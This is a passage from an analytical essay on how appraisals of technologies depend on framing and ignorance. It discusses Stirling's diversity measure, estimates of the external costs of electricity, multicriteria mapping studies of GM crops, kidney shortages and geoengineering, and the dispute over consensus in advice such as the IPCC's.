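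The reserve can also vary between options. Suppose a refrigerator maker is choosing between two gases. Gas A stays in the air for a century, and its listed harms come to £2 million a year. Gas B breaks down within weeks but catches fire easily, and its listed harms come to £5 million a year. If an unlisted disaster would cost £1 billion, B is the better choice when A's yearly chance of causing one exceeds B's by more than 0.3 percentage points. If it would cost £100 million, the gap has to exceed 3 points. The maker still doesn't know these chances, but its engineers can use the thresholds to debate whether a gas that lasts for a century deserves a larger reserve than one that lasts for weeks.

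### Warning signs and monitoring

The European Environment Agency thinks that some properties of a chemical justify caution even before any specific harm is known. CFCs were artificial and new, lasted a long time, and spread everywhere. People could therefore have deduced from the start that any problem CFCs caused would take many years to go away, even though nobody could say what the problem would be. The agency suggests screening out chemicals that persist in the environment or accumulate in living things, which should make future surprises smaller.

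That is plausible, but the European Environment Agency's evidence comes from case studies of things that went wrong. These cases do not show how many harmless substances would have failed the same test. The agency also acknowledges that most of its case-study authors took part in the events they describe and hold strong views about them.

Stirling's matrix lists monitoring first among the responses to ignorance. It works best when it is broad and long-term, because people cannot know in advance what to measure. The discovery of the ozone hole is mixed evidence for monitoring. Long-running measurements revealed the hole, but they were not part of the programme designed to watch for ozone loss. More research doesn't always reduce ignorance. When Canadian scientists added more biological data to a model of how fish species interact, the species became harder to predict.

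### Collingridge's dilemma and the value of a way back

Monitoring is of little use if people cannot act on what they find. This is a danger because, as Collingridge's dilemma holds, a technology is easy to change only before anyone knows its harms. In the 1930s a refrigerator company could easily have chosen another gas. By 1985 CFCs were harder to replace because they were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning electronics.

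In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that better forecasting would not reveal a technology's harms early enough, so he concentrated on keeping technologies easy to change after they had spread. Stirling divides this aim into reversibility, which is whether anyone could undo a technology's effects, and flexibility, which is how easily the companies and institutions committed to it could change direction.

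An appraisal can compare the flexibility of two options without identifying the harm they might do. Suppose two coolants both turn out to do unforeseen damage at the same steady rate until people stop using them. If industry needs two years to abandon the first and ten to abandon the second, the second will do five times as much damage during its phase-out, whatever the damage is.

Flexibility is not enough when a substance has lasting effects. Even if every CFC factory had closed in 1985, the gas already in the air would have gone on destroying ozone for decades. Such substances need more caution at the start, even if their makers could easily switch to something else.

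Resilience, another of Stirling's responses, is the ability to recover from a shock. A hospital with its own generator can keep operating after a power cut even if nobody predicted the cause. But generators, short contracts and spare capacity all cost money. Where several technologies have a similar balance of advantages and drawbacks, including cost, Stirling would give priority to the most reversible. This rule offers little help when the reversible option is clearly worse in other ways.

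### Measuring diversity

Stirling's remaining response is to avoid depending on one technology. In the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, argued that diversity has three parts. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly they share the total, and disparity is how different they are from one another. He combined them in one formula:

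Δ = Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α × (pᵢpⱼ)^β

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two options, dᵢⱼ is the difference between them, and the sum counts each pair once. The exponent α controls how much the differences matter, and β controls how much the shares matter. When both are 1, the formula multiplies each pair's difference by its two shares and adds up the results.

Suppose a country gets a third of its electricity from each of gas, wind and nuclear power, and planners score the difference between each pair as 1. Each pair contributes 1 × ⅓ × ⅓, or 0.11, and the three pairs add up to 0.33. If coal replaces nuclear power, and the difference between coal and gas is only 0.2, the total falls to 0.24. The table adds a third system in which the original three sources supply 90%, 5% and 5%.

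| α | β | What the result reflects | Gas, wind, nuclear (equal) | Gas, wind, coal (equal) | Gas, wind, nuclear (90/5/5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Variety (number of pairs) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | Balance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | Disparity | 3 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | Diversity | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The last row shows a clear difference between the three systems that counting types would miss. But the measure does not meet all of Stirling's own requirements. One is that, for a given set of options and differences, diversity should be highest when the shares are equal. In the system with coal, raising wind to 48% and cutting coal and gas to 26% each increases the score from 0.24 to 0.26. That is sensible, since coal and gas are nearly the same, but it means that balance is not a separate quality in the formula. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*,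 argues that the measure does not solve the problem of combining variety and balance, and proposes calculating all three parts separately.

Deciding how different the options are is a harder problem. Stirling treats these differences as judgements that vary with perspective, and he offers the formula as a way to explore them rather than as an objective score. But under ignorance, nobody knows which differences will matter. When manufacturers began to replace asbestos, they first turned to other fibrous minerals, some of which had fibres of a similar size and caused similar, though much smaller, harm. A planner who compared the materials by chemistry or supplier might have scored them as highly disparate and missed the similarity in their fibres.

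### Whether ignorance can block anything

New technologies, old technologies and doing nothing might all have effects that nobody has imagined. That possibility is a reason to choose one option over another only when someone can point to a relevant difference between them, such as one option releasing a gas that lasts for a century or requiring a reactor programme that would take decades to abandon. Critics worry that an appeal to ignorance could stop every new technology, but an appeal that applies equally to every option gives no reason to prefer the alternatives.

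Some appeals to ignorance fail this test. Stirling and colleagues note that vaccines could interact with diseases in unpredicted ways. Without further detail, that is no reason to prefer going unvaccinated, because epidemics can also bring surprises and their known harms are severe. Surprises can also be good. Stirling mentions the laser, which scientists invented long before they had much use for it.

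Stirling denies that precaution automatically requires a ban, and the European Environment Agency accepts that too much precaution can deprive society of useful inventions and lines of research. How often this happens is disputed. In the agency's second *Late Lessons* collection, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four of them to be real false alarms. This suggests that critics of precaution have overstated their examples, but the study does not count products that companies never developed because they expected regulators to object.

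### The price of diversity

Stirling concedes that diversity also usually costs money, because it means using options that seem to perform less well and giving up some economies of scale. He therefore multiplies diversity by a weight δ, which represents how much it is worth, and adds the result to the performance of the options. If gas scores 10 for performance, wind 9 and nuclear power 8, an all-gas system scores 10 with no diversity. Equal shares give an average performance of 9 and a diversity of 0.33, so the mixed system is better only if δ is above 3. The formula does not determine δ, but it lets a minister see how much performance she would give up for the added diversity.

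The objection that more technologies bring more hazards is harder to answer. Suppose three technologies each have an independent 1% chance of an unforeseen disaster. A country that uses all three equally has almost a 3% chance of at least one. If the damage is proportional to use, each disaster is a third as large, and the expected loss is the same as from relying on one technology. If the damage grows with the square of use, each disaster is a ninth as large, and diversity cuts the expected loss by two thirds. But if even a little use can do the full damage, the expected loss triples.

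Diversity is a poor response to hazards that can spread by themselves. Electricity planners have good reason to divide supply between gas, wind and nuclear power if they fear an unexpected fault in one of them. The same reasoning would not justify opening three kinds of laboratory for dangerous viruses when one would be enough, because an escape from any of them could start an epidemic.

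## Evidence that conclusions depend on framing

Planners need some idea of how much harm gas, wind and nuclear power each do before they can sensibly divide electricity supply between them. Since the early 1980s, economists have tried to express this harm in money. They call it an external cost, which is a cost that a producer imposes on other people without paying for it, such as the asthma that coal smoke causes near a power station. With reliable figures, a government could tax each source by the right amount and leave the rest to the market. These attempts are a good test of Stirling's argument because dozens of competent teams have tried to answer what looks like the same question.

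### Sixty-three studies of electricity

In *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, Sundqvist and Soderholm (2002) collected studies from the 1980s and 1990s that estimated the total external cost of a unit of electricity. They excluded studies of a single impact, such as global warming, and could not obtain a few others. They converted the results to 1998 US dollars. They list about forty studies in detail, and their overall comparison draws on 63. Stirling co-wrote a 2004 account of this work with them and used the comparison in his 2010 comment in *Nature*.

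The table gives their results in dollars per megawatt-hour, which is roughly what a European household uses in a few months.

| Source | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 36 | 0.04 | 64 | 677 |
| Oil | 20 | 0.30 | 91 | 399 |
| Gas | 31 | 0.03 | 26 | 132 |
| Nuclear | 21 | 0.003 | 8 | 645 |
| Hydro | 16 | 0 | 3 | 263 |
| Wind | 18 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Solar | 11 | 0 | 8 | 22 |
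| Biomass | 22 | 0 | 27 | 221 |

At the time, electricity from the cheapest new power stations cost $25 to $70 per megawatt-hour over their lifetime. The external cost of coal could therefore be negligible or about ten times the cost of generating the power.

Every range in the table includes all the values from $0.30 to $8.80, so someone who could pick any value within each range could put the eight sources in any of the 40,320 possible orders.

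That figure exaggerates the disagreement because it allows combining one team's lowest value for coal with another team's highest value for wind. Comparing values within each study is more informative. Ten of the sets of estimates that Sundqvist and Soderholm list in detail cover both coal and wind. Nine of them show wind doing less harm than coal, with the highest figure for wind below the lowest for coal. The exception is the oldest study, from 1982, whose estimates for coal range from $0.60 to $441.

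Sundqvist and Soderholm tentatively draw a similar conclusion. Coal and oil tend to have the highest external costs, and wind, solar and hydropower the lowest. This pattern remained when Sundqvist allowed for differences in method, national income and how much of the fuel's life cycle each study covered. Biomass had noticeably higher external costs than the other renewables, which is a reason to doubt subsidies that treat all renewables alike.

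The studies conflict most over nuclear power. In 1988 the economist Olav Hohmeyer put its external cost in Germany at $72 to $149, against $24 to $65 for fossil fuels. In 1992 David Pearce and colleagues put it at $8 in Britain, against $27 to $144 for coal. Hohmeyer included charges for using up a limited resource and for public spending on research. These two charges made up more than 80% of his lower estimate for nuclear power, which would fall from $72 to less than $15 without them.

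Sundqvist and Soderholm doubt that either item belongs in Hohmeyer's total. The market price of uranium already reflects its scarcity, and the prices of most such resources had been falling. But they accept that Hohmeyer was asking a broader question than other economists, about the costs and benefits of replacing existing power stations. A reader who saw only his total would have mistaken it for an answer to the narrower question the other economists asked.

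### How much of the spread comes from framing

Some of the spread in results reflects real differences between power stations, so accurate studies of different stations should disagree. A station upwind of a large city harms more people than one on a remote coast. Emissions also vary with technology. Pearce and colleagues assumed that an old British coal station released nearly twelve times as much of one major air pollutant per unit of electricity as a new one.

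A fairer test of framing keeps the place and the pollutant the same and changes only the method. The California Energy Commission did this in 1993. It valued air pollution in several districts by two methods. Under the damage cost approach, analysts estimate the harm a pollutant does and put a price on it. Under the abatement cost approach, they use the cost of controlling the pollutant, on the assumption that lawmakers who required the controls thought the harm at least that large. These are the results for Ventura County, in dollars per pound:

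| Pollutant | Damage cost | Abatement cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.08 | 10.85 |
| Particulates | 16.05 | 1.18 |

A pound of particulates is about fifteen times as bad as a pound of nitrogen oxides when measured by damage cost, but nitrogen oxides are about nine times as bad as particulates when measured by abatement cost. The order reverses even though the air, the people breathing it and the agency doing the calculations are the same.

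The two methods are not necessarily equally good. The abatement approach assumes that existing rules are ideal, which would make the study unnecessary. It can also rest on factual errors. In 1991, analysts valued American sulphur dioxide at the cost of fitting power stations with scrubbers, about $1,500 to $2,000 a ton. Many stations switched to low-sulphur coal instead, and for most of the period from 1992 to 1997 a permit to emit a ton cost only $100 to $200. Better forecasting could have reduced this error about costs, so counting it as an effect of framing would overstate framing's influence.

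Choices about values are harder to correct. ExternE, a large European Commission research project, at first valued deaths from air pollution using the "value of a statistical life". It set this at $2.6 million, which is what 100,000 people would pay in total to prevent one expected death if each would pay $26 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. It later also valued deaths by the years of life lost, which cut the value of the same deaths by a factor of up to 100 because many victims lose only a little time. Around the same time, the project began to include deaths from long-term exposure, which pushed the totals back up.

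Estimates of damage from global warming had a similar effect. ExternE's average estimates for carbon dioxide ranged from about $5.50 to $125 per megawatt-hour. The mid-point was $17 with future damage discounted at 3% a year, and $43 at 1%. The $26 difference is about what the cheapest new power stations cost to build and run per megawatt-hour. Climate research could narrow the range, but it cannot settle how much weight people alive today should give to those born in 2100. In 1995 the project's team wrote that valuing these impacts requires "important normative judgements" and that consensus was remote.

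The wording of a question also matters. Economists can ask people what they would pay for cleaner air, or what payment they would accept to go without it. In standard theory the two answers should usually be close, but in surveys the second is often several times larger. Part of the gap may arise because some people think clean air is theirs by right and object to selling it. Economists generally prefer the first question for the practical reason that people cannot offer more than they have, but this choice also leads to lower values for the environment.

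ExternE's results for coal allow a rough comparison between the effects of such choices and the effects of location. The project published ranges for ten countries, using broadly the same method. The low estimates run from $8 in Sweden to $96 in France, a factor of about eleven, and the high ones from $169 in Sweden to $677 in Belgium, a factor of four. Within a single country, the high estimate is between three times (France) and twenty-one times (Belgium) the low one. So changing the assumptions mattered at least as much as changing the country, though the comparison is imperfect because a national range can cover different plants as well as different assumptions.

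Estimates for Norwegian hydropower also suggest that conclusions depend on framing. A 1993 study based on abatement cost put its external cost at $27 to $263, while ExternE's 1995 figure, based on damage cost, was about $3. The list of impacts does not explain the gap, since ExternE's estimate was lower even though it priced ten kinds of impact and the earlier study only six. Differences between the rivers studied may explain some of the gap.

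Statistical work suggests that the choice of method has a large effect on results. Sundqvist analysed more than forty studies and found that those using damage costs for individual plants were more likely to produce low figures. Studies that followed a fuel from the mine onwards produced higher figures than those that considered only the power station. The thesis *Electricity externality studies* also tested the most common explanation for the spread, that the plants were in different places, and found that the data did not support it as the main cause.

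This does not show that location is unimportant. ExternE supplied results for fifteen European countries using one approach, so the effects of method and location are hard to separate, and the 63 studies are far from independent. Most of the studies beyond the forty or so listed in detail come from secondary sources that do not report the studies' methods. The true external cost of coal is unknown, so nobody can check which estimates came closest.

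Nobody can say exactly how much of the spread comes from each cause, but the California figures show that the choice of method alone can reverse a ranking, and the ExternE figures suggest that value judgements can change a total tenfold. The evidence does not support treating every ranking as equally defensible, because wind beats coal under nearly every set of assumptions tried. Nuclear power's position, however, depends heavily on what an analyst counts.

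Later work has not removed the problem. *The hidden costs of energy and mobility* (Sovacool, Kim and Yang, 2021) extended this kind of survey to transport, where analysts must also consider traffic congestion. *Carbon intensity of electricity* (Citterio, Golinucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still lack a common method for calculating the carbon footprint of electricity. A carbon footprint is a physical quantity, so their methods differ even before anyone puts a price on the damage.

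### How multicriteria mapping works

The electricity studies show that experts disagree, but readers have to infer why. In the late 1990s Stirling helped to develop multicriteria mapping, an interview method, to record the reasons directly. The Kenyan maize project used it to produce its separate rankings. The *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) describes the current version, which uses a web-based tool.

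The researchers begin with a focal goal, a broad aim that people on all sides can accept, such as "how can this city manage its waste in more sustainable ways?" A question about where to build the incinerator would not qualify, because opponents of incineration would think it biased. The researchers then recruit people with conflicting views, partly by asking who would win and lose under each option. An interview has five steps and takes about two to three hours:

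1. **Choose options.** Everyone appraises the same core options, usually no more than about six if they are not specialists. Participants can add others.
2. **Define criteria.** Participants decide for themselves what matters. Coburn and colleagues advise against supplying a starting list, which might steer them.
3. **Score the options.** For each criterion, participants give each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score and explain the gap. This step takes longest, at 60 to 90 minutes.
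4. **Assign weights.** Participants state how much each criterion matters compared with the others.
5. **Review the ranks.** The software displays the resulting order, and participants can return to any earlier step if it looks wrong to them.

The ranking comes from a weighted sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is an option's score on a criterion, w is the weight of that criterion, and R is the option's overall score. The weights add up to 1. The software calculates R twice, once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones, so each option gets a range. It first puts the scores on a common scale, a step the following example leaves out.

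Suppose a housing association is comparing two invented designs of home battery, X and Y. A tenant scores them from 0 to 100, where a higher score for cost means a cheaper battery:

| Option | Safety | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 40 to 80 | 70 to 90 |
| Y | 60 to 70 | 30 to 60 |

The tenant cares mostly about fires and gives safety a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2. X's pessimistic score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70, or 46, and its optimistic score is 82. Y's scores are 54 and 68, so Y ranks above X under pessimistic assumptions but below it under optimistic ones.

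The association's treasurer accepts the same scores but weights safety at 0.3 and cost at 0.7. X then scores from 61 to 87 and Y from 39 to 63, so X is ahead on both the pessimistic and the optimistic scores. The ranges still overlap slightly, so someone who expected the worst from X and the best from Y would put Y ahead by 63 to 61.

The advice depends on w, the weight given to safety. X's pessimistic score is 70 − 30w and Y's is 30 + 30w, so Y leads on pessimistic scores when w is above two thirds. X leads on optimistic scores at every weight. When w is below a quarter, even X's pessimistic score is higher than Y's optimistic score, so the researchers can tell the association that X is the better choice for anyone who gives safety that little weight. Between a quarter and two thirds, X still leads as long as people are equally hopeful about both batteries. Above two thirds, Y is the better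 choice for cautious people.

Averaging would hide this, as it would with the two toxicologists. The mid-points of the tenant's ranges are 64 for X and 61 for Y, and the treasurer's are 74 and 51. The two people's average is 69 for X and 56 for Y, so X appears clearly better, even though a tenant who worries about fires has a good reason to want Y. Coburn and colleagues warn that using the method to produce one combined view closes down the appraisal.

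### What the method builds in

Participants choose their criteria, scores and weights, but other people make some of the important decisions. The researchers set the core options, which Coburn and colleagues acknowledge is a necessary compromise. They suggest an oversight panel drawn from rival camps, and ask researchers to name the most obvious option they left out.

The interviewer may also influence the result. Someone who raises an eyebrow at a score of 90, or asks for reasons only when a score is surprising, could unintentionally shift the whole ranking. Coburn and colleagues tell interviewers to be neutral, ask open questions and challenge participants only to get a clearer record of their reasons. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't measure how much interviewers affect the ranking. A good check would be to have two interviewers question the same people separately and compare the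 ranks, though the second interview might differ simply because the participants had thought about the matter more.

Adding up scores assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for any weakness on another. With equal weights, a battery that scores 0 for safety and 100 for cost gets 50 overall, which beats one that scores 45 on both. Many people would refuse to have the first in their home at any price. The method partly deals with this by letting participants set principles that an option must satisfy, as well as criteria they can trade off.

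The ranges also need careful reading. A pessimistic total assumes that an option does badly on every criterion at once. If a battery's fire risk and price are unrelated, it is less likely to do badly on both than on just one, so the range probably overstates the overall uncertainty. One participant may give a wide range because batteries differ from brand to brand, and another because she doesn't trust the tests, but their bars on the chart would look identical. Coburn and colleagues therefore treat people's reasons as at least as important as their numbers.

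Putting scores on a common scale can make the ranking of two options depend on a third. Suppose two batteries are compared on a scale where the worst option on each criterion gets 0 and the best gets 100. Adding a very expensive third battery stretches the cost scale and shrinks the gap between the first two batteries' cost scores, which can change their overall order. Arrow's conditions rule out this kind of dependence.

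Finally, the analysts sort participants into groups, such as industry or government, and can report each group's average or its extremes. If they put the tenant and the treasurer together in a "housing sector" group, a chart of averages would not show their disagreement. Coburn and colleagues ask analysts to try different groupings and to show participants the interim results.

### GM oilseed rape

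The method's first prominent test was on GM oilseed rape in Britain, reported by Stirling and Mayer in *Rethinking risk* (1999). They worked with GeneWatch, a group critical of GM crops, and consulted Green Alliance and other environmental and consumer organisations. The main funder, Unilever, had commercial reasons to want the public to accept GM ingredients, so the study had backers on more than one side of the GM debate.

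Twelve people from across the national debate took part. They appraised six core options for growing the crop: organic farming, integrated pest management (which uses chemicals only when other methods fail), conventional intensive farming, and three versions of GM farming under different controls. Participants could add their own options.

Official assessments at the time usually asked only whether a single GM crop was worse for health or the environment than the conventional crop. In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, Stirling and Mayer (2001) complain that such procedures leave out many kinds of impact and routinely exclude social and cultural ones. The twelve participants in their study could choose their own criteria, and they also considered matters such as farm incomes, consumer choice and ethics.

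The GM options ranked near the top for some participants and near the bottom for others. Organic farming did fairly well for most participants. Changing the weights usually made less difference than one might expect, and the larger differences came from the scores and the assumptions behind them.

Scores can depend on framing too, although many textbooks on decision analysis treat them as the factual part of an appraisal and weights as the place for values. Suppose two participants both have a criterion called "environment". One thinks of the chemicals sprayed on the field and gives GM rape 80 because it needs fewer of them. The other thinks of birds and insects across the whole farm and gives it 30. They could agree on every weight and still rank the options differently, but an analyst who tested only the weights would miss this and conclude that the ranking was robust.

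But scores can also differ because people disagree about facts, such as how far pollen travels or whether farmers will spray less. Field trials could settle some of these disputes. An analyst cannot tell from the scores alone whether people disagree about facts or about what "environment" means, and so has to go back to the interview notes.

Twelve people chosen for their different views cannot show what share of the public, or even of experts, would prefer organic oilseed rape, and a thirteenth might have ranked the options in a new way. The researchers also built some of the disagreement into the study by inviting opponents, such as a biotechnology company and an environmental group. The study is better evidence against the claim that all well-informed people would reach the same ranking once they had seen the science, since a few well-informed people who did not are enough to refute it.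 Agreement among the participants is also more informative than disagreement, because an option that does well with people who were chosen to disagree has passed a fairly hard test.

Stirling and Mayer call the study a pilot and describe its lessons for policy as "modest". They regard it mainly as a demonstration that the method is practical.

### Specialists and citizens on the shortage of kidneys

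The twelve participants in the GM study were already familiar with the debate. Jacquelin Burgess, Stirling and colleagues wanted to know whether members of the public could carry out the same kind of appraisal, and in 2007 they reported on a British trial in *Public Understanding of Science*. The trial concerned the shortage of kidneys for transplant.

The Deliberative Mapping method combines multicriteria mapping with citizens' panels. Specialists appraise the options in individual interviews. Citizens meet in small panels over several sessions, where they learn about the options, choose their own criteria and score the options. The two groups also meet in a joint workshop, where the citizens can question the specialists about their reasons. Some fifty people took part in the kidney trial, about two thirds of them members of the public.

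A surgeon might frame the problem as how to find more kidneys. The organisers framed it more broadly, so the options included transplants from animals, stem cells, better transplant services, living donors, a law presuming consent to donation, and healthier living to prevent kidney disease. An appraisal of transplant technologies would leave out prevention, which produces no kidneys.

Burgess and colleagues report both shared judgements and continuing disagreements. Many of the citizens scored transplants from animals poorly, for example, while improvements to existing services were much less controversial. The trial is evidence that opening up an appraisal doesn't always produce a confusing spread of opinions. Some options do well from most points of view, and a map can show this more convincingly than a negotiated consensus because each person scored the options before anyone compared the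 results.

The citizens may have reached similar conclusions to the specialists because both had good reasons, or because the citizens deferred to confident doctors in the workshop. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group of citizens who went through the same process without meeting the specialists. Its panels were also too small to represent the British public, and they had spent far more time on the subject than most people will.

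### Geoengineering and its alternatives

Geoengineering means deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate. Carbon proposals would remove carbon dioxide from the air, while solar proposals would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. *Appraising Geoengineering* (Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues, 2012) reviewed existing appraisals of these ideas and found that their results varied substantially. It traced the variation to framing effects, usually hidden, that came from the context and the choice of method.

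One such choice was which alternatives to compare. Many appraisals compared geoengineering proposals with each other and left out ordinary ways of cutting emissions. In these comparisons, stratospheric particles can look attractive because they would act fast and cost little compared with other geoengineering. A hurried reader might then mistake the best form of geoengineering for the best response to climate change.

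Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues (2013), in *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal*, used multicriteria mapping to compare carbon and solar geoengineering with a wider range of responses to climate change, such as generating low-carbon energy. A small but varied group of experts and stakeholders appraised the options. Their rankings differed, but they generally ranked geoengineering below cutting emissions, and stratospheric particles did particularly badly.

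Two changes probably contributed to this result. The researchers had added stronger alternatives to geoengineering, which can lower its rank even if nobody thinks any less of it. They also let participants choose their own criteria, and someone who cares about international conflict or about who would control the global temperature will mark down a proposal that looked good on speed and cost. The study made both changes at once, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. An experiment could do so by giving some participants the short list of options and others the long one, with the same criteria for everybody.

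*Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* (Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan, 2014) repeated the exercise with citizens as well as specialists. When Bellamy announced the results, he reported that the alternatives that cut emissions had again outperformed geoengineering. Because the participants were partly of a different kind, this second result makes it less likely that the first depended on who took part. But the two studies share a research team and a method, and the organisers of both had decided in advance to include the alternatives. Someone who thinks governments will fail to cut emissions whatever an appraisal recommends could object that the fair comparison is between geoengineering and a much hotter planet. The ranking might well be different on that baseline.

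### Effects on decisions

Researchers have used multicriteria mapping on subjects including energy strategy, food production, radioactive waste, obesity and the kidney shortage, according to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* page. This range shows that the method is adaptable, but it is much weaker evidence that the method changed decisions by ministers, companies or hospitals.

Influence of this kind is hard to trace. England adopted presumed consent for organ donation in 2020, long after the kidney trial had considered it, and by then campaigners, doctors and the example of Wales had all played a part. The electricity studies gave governments the single figures they usually ask for, but Sundqvist and Soderholm found that the studies had only a limited effect on policy.

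None of the mapping studies tested whether people given a map decide differently from people given a recommendation. Researchers could give one group of officials the full set of rankings for oilseed rape and another group only the average, then compare the groups' decisions and how well they can explain them to a farmer who disagrees.

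## Whether appraisal should be opened up: the argument and its critics

Nobody has tested whether officials decide better with a map of rankings than with a single recommendation, so the case for opening up depends mostly on argument. Stirling makes it in pieces across several papers. Put together, it has four premises:

1. The conclusions of an appraisal depend on its framing.
2. Evidence alone does not single out one framing as correct.
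3. Advisers who hide this make political choices themselves, or leave them to whoever can put pressure on advisers.
4. Advisers can show the dependence in practice, and governments can still decide.

Stirling concludes that advisers should normally report how the best option changes with the framing. He also assumes that advisers should leave political choices to people who answer to the public. Someone who would rather let ecologists decide how much skylarks matter could accept all four premises and still want a single recommendation. Most critics share Stirling's assumption but dispute the premises.

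The studies of electricity and GM crops support the first premise, but researchers chose those subjects partly because people were already arguing about them. If every reasonable framing favours the same option, an open report and a closed one lead to the same decision. Stirling's defenders can answer that nobody knows whether the ranking of options is stable until somebody varies the framing. This is a good reason to vary the framing in every appraisal, but it supports publishing a long plural report only when the ranking changes.

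### Bad framings and false balance

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same football records and asked whether referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, the geographer Mike Hulme cites this experiment as evidence that similarly qualified experts can draw different conclusions from identical data.

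Some of the 29 analyses may still have been better than others. Some framings contain mistakes, and a report that gave equal space to people who blame the MMR vaccine for autism would mislead parents. Critics of journalism call this false balance, and it can mislead even readers who can see the correct figures.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 people the exact percentages of a panel of leading economists who had voted each way on a statement. Some also read a comment from an economist on each side. When the panel was nearly unanimous, people who read the comments perceived less agreement than those who did not, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Experiments with film reviews produced a similar pattern, though the effects were modest.

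This is awkward for plural advice because the obvious remedy for false balance is to state how many experts hold each view, and Koehler's readers already had that information.

Two of the dissenters, however, questioned how the statements were framed. On whether letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare, 86% of the panel agreed and 4% disagreed. The dissenter whom Koehler quoted thought it "probably a good policy, but some people will lose", and so was questioning what "welfare" leaves out. On whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. The dissenter there questioned the choice of options, objecting that both approaches were ineffective.

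So the comments distorted readers' idea of how far economists agreed, but the percentages alone would have hidden two framings that a minister might want to consider. A conditional report, which Koehler did not test, could do better than either. It could say, for example, that nearly all the economists expect higher fares to bring out more taxis, and that the case for higher fares depends on how much passengers who cannot afford them should count.

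Stirling answers the charge of false balance by saying that many framings can be defended, but not all. In his 2010 comment, he asks advisers for "alternative reasonable interpretations", which excludes unreasonable ones, but he gives no test for telling them apart. Two fairly modest tests would settle many cases. Advisers can reject a framing that relies on a factual claim the evidence contradicts, such as the supposed link between MMR and autism. They can also reject a framing whose supporters refuse to apply the same standard to the options they like, as when a campaigner counts every possible surprise from GM maize but none from conventional maize.

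Many framings pass both tests. No measurement can show whether to discount future damage at 1% or 3%, or whether skylarks matter more than cheap sugar. The second premise is therefore true in a limited form, because evidence rules out some framings but leaves several. That is enough for Stirling's argument, since somebody still has to choose among the rest. But it also means that advisers must rule out some framings before they open up the appraisal, and they should name the ones they rejected.

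### Who gains from a single answer

Stirling's third premise concerns power. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, he argues that interested parties have strong incentives to pick the assumptions that produce the number they want. He gives the example of nuclear safety, where regulators' models implied that a typical reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, he puts the actual rate at more than once in 4,000 reactor-years.

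A single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting them as one accident halves the rate to about one in 8,000, which is still more than a hundred times the modelled figure. That gap is good evidence that the models were wrong, but weak evidence that anyone pressured the modellers, because engineers who honestly overlooked the possibility that one wave could disable several reactors would have made the same error.

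The clearest case of pressure Stirling experienced was the attempts to damage his career during the GM Science Review, which was an unusually open exercise. He accepts that plural advice is not immune to pressure, but argues that it makes the pressure easier to see, as the panel's minutes did.

Opening up may also give politicians more discretion. A minister who receives four rankings can pick the one that suits a party donor and truthfully claim expert support. Stirling would reply that she must then defend the assumption behind that ranking, such as leaving out the medical costs of diesel fumes. She will have to do so only if the report is public and somebody asks her about it.

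### The value of agreement

Defenders of consensus think Stirling overlooks what agreed statements achieve. Their main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Scientists write its reports, and government representatives approve the summaries line by line. According to Hulme, Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, wanted to bring order to what he saw as "chaos" in public perceptions of climate science.

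The IPCC has largely done that. For years it estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and this range gave governments a common starting point. Governments also approve each line of its summaries, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the science later.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, criticised the IPCC from within the climate field. Michael Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. They argued that climate science had established its general credibility, so governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than further consensus. Their main example was the 2007 assessment's projection that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. According to the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, that range left out rapid changes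 in the flow of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets because the models could not represent them. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, though over a much longer period.

The upper end of the range was therefore lower than in the previous assessment, even though scientists had recently seen ice shelves break up faster than their models allowed. The summary mentioned that the ice sheets might contribute more, and the full chapters explained the limits of the models. But Oppenheimer and his co-authors thought policymakers would focus on the numbers. They compared this with ozone assessments before 1985, which played down a type of chemical reaction that worried some scientists and later helped explain the ozone hole.

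*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in reply, rejected this account. It objected to "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The dispute is partly about whether the IPCC had reported the risk by mentioning it in a caveat but leaving it out of the range. In 2021 the IPCC moved closer to what Oppenheimer had wanted by stating, alongside its likely range, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

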